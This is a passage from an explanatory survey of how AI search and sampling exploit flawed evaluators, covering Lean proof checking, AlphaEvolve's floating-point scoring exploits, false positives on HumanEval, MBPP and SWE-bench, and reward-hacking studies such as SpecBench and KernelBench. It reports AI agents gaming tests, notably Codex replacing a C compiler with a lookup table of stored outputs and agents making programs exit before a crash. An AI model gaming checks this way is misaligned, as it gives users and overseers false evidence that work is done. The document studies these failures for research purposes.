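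This bettor argues that companies have a financial incentive to train ever stronger models against Lean, because it checks any proof automatically. Reinforcement learning has regularly produced models that cheat, and the bettor sees no reason to expect Lean to be an exception. Code can also be very hard to read, even for experts. The bettor has worked in computer security, where some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, and thinks nobody can ever guarantee that no holes remain.

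The other bettor, who writes and reviews metaprograms for Lean, agrees with much of this and expects both more bugs and more cheating models, but doubts that a cheat could survive inspection. Exploits tend to be brittle. Lean's front end immediately rejects the invalid definition from the Collatz file if it is written as ordinary source code, and a program could run this test on every definition in a suspicious project. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call certain unusual functions, which reviewers can search for. Comparator's exported file contains only data, so experts can examine it in many ways without running anything the attacker wrote.

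These arguments are good for bugs in the proof kernel, and the Collatz case supports them, but they are less convincing for misformalisation, which the bettor admits giving little attention. A wrong definition needs no unusual functions or invalid expressions. It may be one line among the thousands needed to state a modern theorem, and every proof kernel will accept it. The volume of material adds to the difficulty, and the bettor worries about a small exploit hidden in a very large project. Comparator requires a trusted statement, but if the definitions behind that statement are also AI-written and nobody has read them closely, 48 hours is not very long.

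### Constructions that exploit the scoring program

In much AI-assisted mathematics, the goal is to find an object rather than a proof, such as an arrangement of points or a shape with a large area. A scoring program then replaces the proof kernel. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and usually had it write programs to search for the object instead of writing the object directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. A false construction with the top score therefore becomes the starting point for later programs.

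Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, wrote on his blog in November 2025 that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in their scoring code. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner is exactly the same distance from four other corners. The scoring program treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the program counted unequal distances as equal.

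A small example shows why this works. Take the points (0, 0), (10¹⁰, 0) and (10¹⁰, 1). The squared distances from the first point to the other two are

$$10^{20}\quad\text{and}\quad 10^{20}+1.$$

Computers normally store such numbers in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits. Both numbers round to 10²⁰, so the program treats them as equal. It would accept two tight clusters of four corners each, far apart, because every corner would seem equally far from all four corners in the other cluster.

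Exact arithmetic fixes this. With whole-number coordinates, the computer keeps all 21 digits of the squared distances and finds that they differ by 1. The method also works for fractions and square roots, which a computer can store as exact expressions. Tao also mentions interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value. This works well for conditions such as "this area is at least 2", but it can't confirm that two distances are equal, because they could differ slightly even if their ranges overlap.

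A finer tolerance would not have reliably fixed the problem, because the search could have moved the corners closer together until they met the new limit. Requiring a minimum distance between corners would stop this trick, but the program would still accept distances that are only nearly equal.

Scoring programs have a similar weakness when they test a condition at a limited number of points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

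$$f(x)=-\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

is zero at every one of these points and negative everywhere in between. It passes perfectly and violates the condition almost everywhere. Adding more points wouldn't help against a search that can adjust the function to match them.

The researchers had to deal with this in the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest-area shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve described a sofa's movement as a series of positions. If the scoring program had checked only those positions, a sofa that was too large could have passed through a wall between checks. The researchers instead counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. Using this score, AlphaEvolve rediscovered Gerver's sofa, the optimal shape for the original problem. The score can slightly underestimate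 a valid sofa's area, but it never counts area that would have to pass through a wall.

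## Experiments that sample code until it passes the tests

Few programs come with a formal proof, so systems that sample code usually rely on test suites, which accept wrong answers far more often than a proof kernel does. To measure how often, researchers give each task two suites. They use a small one as the evaluator to select an answer, then check that answer with a larger one kept out of the search. In the sorting example, the function with the stored answers would be selected because it passes the tests on the programmer's three lists, but it would fail a held-out test with the list (9, 7).

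Most of these studies use HumanEval or MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks with a handful of tests for each task. The EvalPlus project added many more tests to both sets, about 80 times as many for HumanEval, and released the extended versions as HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Researchers can therefore sample code until it passes the original tests, then use the extended tests to check whether it is a real solution.

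### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl and colleagues applied this design to models ranging from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They posted their results in 2024 and published them at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. For Command Light, a weak model from Cohere, they drew 1,000 samples per HumanEval task because so many of its attempts failed.

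One MBPP task asks for all the words in a text that have at least four characters. GPT-3.5 wrote a function that splits the text at the spaces and keeps every piece with four or more characters. The function passes the three original tests because they contain no punctuation. An extended test uses a sentence that ends in "at least 4 characters long." and the expected output includes "long". The function fails because it returns "long." with the full stop attached. It would also wrongly keep "mat." because it counts the full stop as a fourth character.

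Models that did worse on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. Stroebl and colleagues estimated each model's accuracy with unlimited samples by averaging the ceiling derived earlier over the tasks. For several models, this estimate was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no amount of sampling would let them catch up. The estimate is least certain for the weakest models. Even with 1,000 samples, Command Light had no accepted program on a substantial fraction of the HumanEval tasks, and its ceiling depends on the assumptions made about those tasks.

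They interpret the pattern as a sign that weaker models write fragile programs that exploit the limits of the tests, perhaps because these models understand the tasks less well. That may be true, but the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule predicts much of the pattern even if wrong programs pass the tests at the same rate for every model.

The published examples of wrong programs also look like ordinary mistakes. One turns decimals into whole numbers when the task is to pick out the positive numbers in a list. Another drops repeated words while sorting, and a third is too slow for large inputs. None stores expected answers or looks for the tests. They are false positives, but few people would call them reward hacking. False positives also tended to be worse code in other ways. When the prompt asked for a particular naming style, a maximum line length or a comment on each line, every model's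 false positives followed the instruction less often than its correct programs did.

#### Charging for wrong answers

A subtle bug in accepted code can do more harm than leaving the task unsolved. To see how this changes the best number of samples, Stroebl and colleagues took 200 samples for each HumanEval task, shuffled them, and went through them until one passed the original tests or the budget of *K* samples ran out. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and returning no answer scored zero. They repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the score for each *K* up to 200.

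When a wrong answer cost four points, the best *K* was five or less for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. This assumes that computing is free. Extra samples go mostly to hard tasks, as explained earlier, and accepted answers to those are often wrong. If an accepted answer is right with probability *p* and a wrong one costs *h* points, accepting it is worth

$$p-h(1-p)$$

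on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *h*/(1 + *h*). With a cost of four, accepted answers have to be right more than 80% of the time. In the model that Stroebl and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, only 37% of accepted answers on hard tasks are right, so sampling on hard tasks loses points once *h* exceeds about 0.6. At a cost of ten points, similar calculations for nearly all the models give a best *K* of zero, meaning that a user should not try at all.

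Accuracy doesn't fall with more sampling in this experiment because the system stops at the first sample that passes the tests. When wrong answers carry no penalty, more sampling can therefore only help or make no difference. The share of wrong answers rose steeply with *K* for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, which made their best *K* much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

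#### How far the results carry

The models date from 2024 or earlier, the tasks are short functions, and people wrote the tests. The models may also have seen the original HumanEval and MBPP tests in training, a possibility that Stroebl and colleagues did not investigate. They say that poorly tested tasks cause much of the effect, but such tasks were common. More than 10% of the accepted programs were wrong on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks that they kept.

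The extended tests are sometimes wrong too. On 28 MBPP tasks, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in how the harness compared large numbers, so Stroebl and colleagues dropped these tasks. Some other tasks don't specify what to do with unusual input such as an empty list, so the extended tests can reject a reasonable program.

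The reliability of the tests varies between benchmarks. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, whose organisers design tests to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 LiveCodeBench programs. It also reports its own check of 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests, of which only four were wrong. Such repairs start from a nearly correct program, so there are fewer ways for them to be wrong.

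### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematics benchmarks often use an even simpler evaluator, which compares the final answer with the known one and ignores how the model got there. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check the reasoning. One problem asks for the largest possible value of |*a*| + |*b*| + |*c*| if

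$$|ax^2+bx+c|\le 1\quad\text{for every } x \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

A Qwen model assumed that the polynomial equals 1 at both ends of the range and −1 in the middle. This gives 8*x*² − 8*x* + 1 and a total of 17. The model confirmed that this polynomial meets the condition but never ruled out a better one. The evaluator accepted the solution because 17 is the right answer.

Wang and colleagues tried several search methods, including best-of-n with up to 256 samples and a reward model to pick the winner. As the number of samples grew, accuracy generally rose by both the automatic check and human judgement. The gap between the two persisted, but Wang and colleagues don't report that more sampling made the problem steadily worse. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and more common for general models than for models specialised in mathematics. Open models and GPT-4o were both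 poor at spotting the flawed solutions.

These false positives matter less than wrong programs to someone who only wants the number. They matter more to someone who needs the reasoning behind it, or if the solutions become training data. Most real uses have no known answer to check against, so the experiment is more relevant to benchmarks and training than to a user with an open question.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to sampling until a pass. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before a sample passed the evaluator, and asked human experts to judge the accepted answers. The experts found that 28% of these answers were false positives on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. The earlier arithmetic predicts this rise, because problems that need more attempts are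 harder. The false-positive rate among all accepted answers rises more slowly, because it still includes the answers to easy problems. A language model used as the judge found the same trend but flagged only 12%, 18% and 24%, so a study that relied on it would have reported about half the rate that the experts found.

An evaluator can also do harm by rejecting good work. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies searches in which an evaluator scores partial solutions. In a typical run, the model writes 64 possible opening steps, and the search keeps the eight that the evaluator scores highest. The model then writes eight continuations of each, and the process repeats until there are eight full solutions. The paper compares this with plain repeated sampling, in which the model writes eight full solutions independently. Under either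 method, a problem counts as solved if any of the final solutions is correct.

Guided search did much better when each method produced a single solution. With an evaluator that scores individual steps, it led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points. On MATH (harder competition problems), guided search with an evaluator that predicts whether a partial solution will succeed lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. With this evaluator, the deficit was 3 points on the easiest problems and 24 on the hardest.

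The researchers traced 77% to 89% of the failed searches to a step where the evaluator discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer. Independent samples avoid this because no evaluator can stop them partway. But the comparison favours them in one way, because someone still has to recognise the correct solution among the 32. If the same evaluator had to pick it out, some of the advantage would probably disappear.

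### Tests written by a model

A programmer who asks for a new function may have no tests, in which case the model has to write them. Stroebl and colleagues left this case open. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied it with four open models and GPT-4o-mini, all released in 2024 or earlier. For each task, a model wrote 64 programs and a set of tests. The researchers used those tests to pick one program, then checked it against hidden tests.

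Picking one of 64 programs beat generating just one in all eleven combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.5 to 23.5 percentage points, with the biggest gain on LiveCodeBench. However, on 4% to 21% of the tasks, the system returned a wrong program even though at least one of the 64 was correct.

He and colleagues then put a false statement into the task description, leaving the function's purpose and the hidden tests unchanged. As a hypothetical example, a prompt for a sorting function might include the false claim that no list contains the same number twice. The model may then write a program that drops repeated numbers. The model also writes its tests from the same prompt, so it may not test any list with repeats, and the faulty program passes them.

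The false statement lowered the accuracy of the selected programs by 4 to 14 points. The models also wrote fewer tests that contradicted it. For the largest Qwen model, the share of such tests fell by 19 percentage points. When He and colleagues removed the statement from the prompt for the tests but kept the same programs, the system missed fewer correct programs, so the tests had caused some of the misses. Selection still beat a single try in all eleven combinations. In ten of them, its lead grew because the false statement lowered the accuracy of single tries more than that of the selected programs.

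Model-written tests can also supplement human ones. Adding a test can only reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but a faulty test will also reject correct programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added model-written tests to 257 programming problems. The false-positive rate fell on 120 of them, but on some problems correct solutions began to fail. When a system samples until a program passes, these rejections mainly add computing time. But if a faulty test rejects every correct solution, only wrong programs can pass.

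### Patches that pass SWE-bench's tests

The tests in SWE-bench come from the developers who resolved the original issues. Those developers wanted to check their own patches (changes to the code) and had no reason to anticipate every wrong patch an AI system might write. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these issues that people checked for quality.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to strengthen the tests. The model wrote new tests for relevant code that the old tests never ran. It also wrote plausible but wrong patches, and then tests to reject them. The top 30 systems on the leaderboard had produced 11,041 patches that passed the old tests, and 2,184 of these (about 20%) failed the new ones. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

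In one issue, Django, a web framework, had to send a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables hold only text, so the official patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", which is text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed. They fail a new test that uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number.

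Manual inspection showed that the new tests required details specific to the official patch on 53 of the 500 issues, so the researchers corrected those tests before counting rejected patches. Excluding the 53 issues would still leave 1,683 rejected patches, or 15% of the total. The researchers also inspected 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. As with HumanEval, mistakes seem more common than deliberate tricks.

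Such estimates depend heavily on how strict the judge is. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong, by comparing their behaviour with that of the official patches and checking a sample by hand. Running all the developers' tests, not just those the benchmark uses, would have missed half of the wrong patches in that sample.

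METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) applied a higher standard by asking whether project maintainers would merge the code. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, after adjusting for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had originally merged. Some rejections were for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so this figure is not the tests' false-positive rate. The AI systems also had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would.

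Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers flagged 4.1% of the tasks for tests that accept incomplete work, while software engineers flagged 9.4%. Many of the other broken tasks have tests that require details the prompt never mentions. Heavy sampling on such a task selects whichever patch happens to guess those details, which has little to do with the patch's quality.

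None of these studies varied the number of attempts, so they don't show that more sampling raises the share of wrong patches. They do support one assumption behind that prediction, that the benchmarks' own tests are no better on harder tasks. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on the easier benchmark. Extra attempts at hard tasks would therefore be checked by tests with similar gaps, and fewer of the patches would be correct.

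### The case for repeated sampling

These error rates are too low to cancel the largest gains from sampling. In the 2024 experiment described earlier, Brown and colleagues raised the share of SWE-bench Lite issues with a passing patch from 15.9% to 56% by drawing 250 samples. For the true gain to be zero, at least 72% of the issues counted as solved would have to be false positives. The studies of SWE-bench Verified found false-positive rates of 1% to 20%, though the rate is probably higher after 250 samples.

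The strongest recent evidence comes from *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026), which used the same pairs of test suites as Stroebl and colleagues and added two other benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder got eight tries per task, and the 32-billion-parameter version got one. The smaller model scored 89.4% on HumanEval+, against 85.1% for the larger one, and 77.8% on MBPP+, against 77.9%. It also scored slightly higher on LiveCodeBench and six points higher on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks. It needed about a quarter of the memory and finished sooner. With eight tries, a 3-billion-parameter version still scored lower than the largest model on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

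This doesn't contradict the accuracy ceiling, since the gap between the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models was small enough to close. Galanti and colleagues also used information beyond the tests. Among the programs that passed, they picked the one the model had given the highest average probability, whereas Stroebl and colleagues took the first one that passed.

The two studies also differ in how they account for the harm of wrong answers. Galanti and colleagues' method always returns an answer, even if every program fails the tests, and so does a single try with the larger model. Higher accuracy therefore means fewer wrong answers, and the small model does better on HumanEval+ no matter how much harm a wrong answer does. Stroebl and colleagues compare giving an answer that may be wrong with giving no answer. Someone who would otherwise use the model's first attempt unchecked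 has good reason to sample more, but should stop early if a person can take over the hard tasks.

Galanti and colleagues also tested a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 50 tries per task and human-written tests to pick the answer.

| Benchmark | One try | Picked from 50 tries | At least one correct in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3% | 93.9% | 98.2% |
| MBPP+ | 77.2% | 83.6% | 88.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8% | 34.3% | 34.3% |
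| BigCodeBench | 26.7% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

The difference between the last two columns is the loss from picking a wrong program when a correct one was available. It is four or five points on three benchmarks and zero on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, sampling gained 40 points and imperfect selection lost only four. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the model already does well, imperfect selection lost nearly as many points as sampling gained.

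Without human tests, a system can try to combine many unreliable ones. The CodeT method looks for groups of programs that pass the same model-written tests. If 20 programs pass the same eight tests out of ten, while a lone program passes nine, CodeT can choose from the 20, on the assumption that the two tests they fail are probably wrong. Galanti and colleagues applied it to 58 combinations of model and benchmark, excluding LiveCodeBench, and it raised accuracy over a single try by a median of 7.3 points. On some tasks, it still did much worse than human-written tests. For example, a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.3% on BigCodeBench with one try, 53.5% with 50 tries and CodeT, and 67.9% with 50 tries and human-written tests.

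To find out why, they drew up to 500 samples per task and worked out how well a perfect selector could have done with the same test results. It would have scored 4 to 8 points higher than CodeT. A further 5 to 19 points were lost because even a perfect selector can't tell a correct program from a wrong one when both pass and fail exactly the same tests. This was clearest on BigCodeBench. LiveCodeBench had a different problem, since none of the 500 programs was correct on 57% of its tasks.

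Another option is to have a model read the candidates and choose one. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained small 1.7-billion-parameter models to do this. The trained models beat majority voting on mathematics and programming problems, and could also choose between answers from stronger models than those used in training. A model that reads the code can detect differences that no test has revealed, but it may also make the same mistakes as the generator, as the test-writing models did when given the same false statement.

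## Experiments that vary the amount of search

Most of the experiments with HumanEval and similar benchmarks drew each program independently. On larger jobs, an AI agent usually writes a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and revises, sometimes for 100 rounds. The earlier arithmetic gives four reasons to expect more exploits from a longer search (hard problems, exploits with top scores, errors in a continuous score, and feedback), but it doesn't give the size of the effect in a real system. To measure the effect, researchers let the same system search for longer and check its output with a metric hidden from the search. Exploitation rose sharply in a study of code optimisation, rose on some tasks in studies of large programs and of robots, and did not rise in a study of agents that type commands into a computer.

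### Large programs with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. They range from a parser for a common data format, which takes about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, to the core of an operating system, which takes about 110,000. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, but not the held-out tests, which combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, so a program that follows it should pass both sets.

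If *s* is the fraction of tests that a program passes, the *reward hacking gap* is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}.$$

A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The agent writes the code, and a search strategy decides which version it works on next. Under Linear, the agent keeps revising one program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises step by step but returns the version with the best visible score. AIDE builds a tree of versions and starts each new one from the most promising so far. In about 2,000 runs, Zhao and colleagues combined these strategies with three agents: OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which ran several other models.

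Most combinations passed nearly all the visible tests, so the visible scores hardly separate good programs from bad ones. The held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code had almost the same visible score under all three strategies, with gaps of 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores. As with the false positives on HumanEval, weaker models did worse.

Gaps were larger on tasks with longer reference solutions. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, or about 50 points from the shortest task to the longest. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

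This comparison is between tasks, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent searches longer on one of them. The larger programs may also do worse simply because their visible tests cover less of the code. The short tasks have an average of 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones have 54 for 45,600 lines, or about one per thousand.

#### The gap over the course of a search

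Zhao and colleagues also tracked how the gap changed over the search steps. The typical gap persisted throughout for all three agents. For Codex and Claude Code, it started small and grew clearly in the later steps. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high throughout and often grew. The typical gap increased after longer search under AIDE and Linear, while it stayed fairly flat under Autoresearch.

The flat curve does not make Autoresearch the safest strategy. Codex had its largest final gap under Autoresearch and its best held-out score under AIDE, while OpenCode had its largest gap under AIDE. The curve may be flat because a strategy that keeps the best version will rarely replace one that passes every visible test, since no later version can score higher on those tests.

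Selection can't explain the increase under Linear, because Linear doesn't choose between versions by score. The agent reads the failing tests and adds code to fix them, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that it often adds a fix for one feature without improving the structure that the features share.

A growing gap also doesn't necessarily mean that the program is getting worse. The agent starts from code that does almost nothing, so the gap starts small, because it can't be larger than the visible score. If a program goes from passing 20% of the visible tests and 10% of the held-out ones to passing 100% and 70%, its gap triples from 10 to 30 points even though the program has improved. A growing gap implies a falling held-out score only after the visible score has reached its maximum.

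#### A table instead of a compiler

In one run, the held-out score certainly fell. The task was to write a C compiler. Codex, working under AIDE, had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later it compiled the visible test programs with GCC, an existing compiler on the same machine, ran them, and stored what each one printed in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" looks up its input in the table and produces a program that prints the stored answer.

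The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE selected it because it scored higher on the visible tests than the genuine compiler, which passed 53%. The table is a much larger version of the sorting function with stored answers. Continued search was clearly harmful here, since stopping earlier would have left the user with a compiler that worked about half the time.

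When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type, only a small share were deliberate exploits. A much larger share had features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. They write that this failure was not deliberate hacking.

#### What the gap measures

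The name "reward hacking gap" is therefore misleading. The gap also counts honest but incomplete work, and probably consists mostly of it. One piece of evidence is a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier written under human supervision, using a different set of tests. It passes 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had optimised it against the visible tests. Nearly all of the gap comes from invalid programs that the compiler should reject but accepts, such as one that declares the same variable twice.

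The compiler is at most a false positive, because it doesn't exploit anything specific in SpecBench. Zhao and colleagues instead interpret this result as evidence that reward hacking also occurs in careful work under human guidance.

A small gap can also be misleading. Some runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because the program didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests, so a small gap is a good sign only if the held-out score is high. The gap is also coarse on tasks with few tests. The database task has 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points.

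If the gaps came mainly from missing tests, adding tests should shrink them. In another experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. The agents seem to have been unable to build some of these combinations even when they could see the tests.

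### Code optimisation over 100 steps

An earlier study by the same four researchers, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), has the largest reported rise. Its agents worked on 43 GPU kernel tasks based on KernelBench and on ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the agent proposed changes, ran the visible evaluation, and used a tree search to choose which version to develop further. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5.

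For GPU kernels, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel by itself, and the hidden score was the speed at which a whole neural network trained with the new kernel. The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it made the kernel faster by itself but training failed or was no faster. On ALE-Bench, the visible score used a few test cases and the hidden score used all of them. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench were reward hacking.

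| Model | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |

These rates are for the ordinary agent without any countermeasure. The models rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, so neither set of rates describes a model's general tendency to exploit evaluators. The ALE-Bench rates are also uncertain, by as much as 19 points for Gemini, because they come from only ten problems.

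Reported reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these numbers the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the share of tasks with a visible gain minus the share with a real gain. This difference isn't quite the percentage of reward hacking, because it also subtracts any tasks where training got faster but the isolated kernel did not. That could be why the figure at step 100 is lower than the overall rate of 73.8%.

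Zhao and colleagues attribute the rise to early steps finding most of the genuine improvements and later steps increasingly selecting exploits. This is plausible, but the same two numbers could also arise because the search finds visible gains on more tasks over time, since a task can't count as reward hacking until it has a visible gain. Suppose that half of all visible gains are not real, however long the search runs. If the agent has found a visible gain on 40% of the tasks by step 10 and on all of them by step 100, the difference rises from 20 to 50 points, even though each gain is as likely to be real as before. Measuring the share of exploits among tasks with a visible gain at each step would help distinguish the two explanations.

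The definition also counts some good kernels. If an operation takes 2% of the training time, a kernel that runs it twice as fast shortens training by only 1%, which a small timing error could hide. Zhao and colleagues do name some clear faults, such as switching off the calculation of gradients, which training needs, or making a kernel work only for a few array shapes. They don't report how much of the 73.8% had such faults and how much was harmless but useless.

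They also had the model review its own search history for signs of reward hacking. When it did this after every new best score, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on KernelBench but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ALE-Bench. Reviews after a random 15% of steps also helped on KernelBench, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not, a pattern that looks more like noise than a real effect.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

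*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* varies the number of candidates, *n*, without any feedback between them. A model proposes *n* short movements for a simulated robot arm. An evaluator simulates each movement for five control steps, scores it for progress and safety, and picks the one with the highest score. The arm carries out that movement and the process repeats, for up to 200 control steps per attempt.

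The researchers deliberately put errors into the evaluator's simulator. In one version, the positions of objects were wrong, typically by about 10 centimetres in each direction. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. The robot's actual environment stayed correct, so the researchers could rescore every chosen movement with an exact simulator. They used 60 combinations of task and difficulty, with ten attempts at each.

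| Evaluator | Candidates | Attempts completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty, average of three versions | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Exact simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Overall, more search helped even with a faulty evaluator. The gain in safe completion was about half as large as with the exact simulator, but the reduction in violations was only a fifth as large.

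Some groups of tasks had worse results with more candidates. On the hardest tasks near simulated human hands, with an evaluator that overestimated the arm's response, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The 12-point fall amounts to six of 50 attempts, which could be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results. With 18 attempts per task instead of ten, the fall was similar, from 77% to 64%. The evaluator's predicted score also fell in this group, so the result doesn't fit the usual pattern, in which the score rises while quality falls.

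The predicted score did rise in one task, where the robot had to place a frying pan and the evaluator misjudged positions. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their exact score fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never completed the task, but it always did when the exact simulator was the evaluator.

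The best evidence for a systematic effect comes from a calculation on saved decisions. The researchers took decisions for which all 75 candidates were on record and worked out which one the evaluator would have chosen from the first 5, the first 10 and so on, considering only movements it predicted to be safe. The number of chosen movements that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Differences between attempts can't explain the rise, because the situations and candidates were the same throughout. However, the count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions in which the evaluator predicted that none would be safe. The count for 75 includes every decision, because the evaluator always predicted that at least one candidate would be safe. If the 268 decisions were unusually dangerous, they could account for some of the 66 additional errors.

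These errors can increase even while total violations fall. With more candidate movements to choose from, the evaluator can avoid the dangers it detects, but it also has more chances to pick a movement whose danger it misses.

It also helped to draw one of the 75 movements at random, with higher chances for higher scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. For the evaluator that overestimated the arm's response, the best such setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2%, slightly above the 49.8% from strict selection with the exact simulator. Part of this may be chance, but the exact simulator also simulates only five control steps ahead, so its top-scoring movement may not be the best one for the whole task.

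### Actions chosen by a second model

In the robot study and both coding studies, a numerical score from the evaluator guides the search. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's choices instead. Its agents work on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as repairing software or configuring a web server by typing commands. At each turn, one model proposes four or eight commands. A second, generally stronger model reads them together with the history of the attempt and picks one to run. The benchmark's tests grade the result once, at the end, and the second model never receives the grade.

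Its instructions are to pick the candidate most likely to make "correct, genuine progress" and to mark down actions that have already failed or that finish too early. It receives the proposed command without the reasoning behind it.

With eight candidates, the share of tasks solved rose from 47.5% to 55.2% for the weaker of the two proposing models and from 73.3% to 76.7% for the stronger. To see whether cheating had contributed, the researchers gave another model the tests and reference solutions and had it examine all 2,300 passing attempts. It classified 17 as reward hacking.

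| Candidates per turn | Passing attempts | Reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

None of the differences from the ordinary agent was statistically significant. There were too few cases to rule out a small change, but enough to detect a rise like the one from 26.4% to 57.8%.

The 17 cases are real exploits. In three of them, the task was to stop a program from crashing as it shut down, and the agent made the program exit before it reached the faulty step. In three others, the agent restored a corrected file from the project's version history instead of repairing the file.

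More candidates need not produce more exploits here, because the result depends on how the second model chooses among them. Suppose that 1% of proposed commands are exploits. If the second model always picks an exploit when there is one, the chance that it picks one from eight candidates is $1-0.99^8$, or 7.7%. If it picks an exploit only when it has no alternative, all eight candidates must be exploits, which practically never happens. Going from one candidate to eight can therefore raise or lower the exploit rate. A timing script, by contrast, always ranks the faster program higher.

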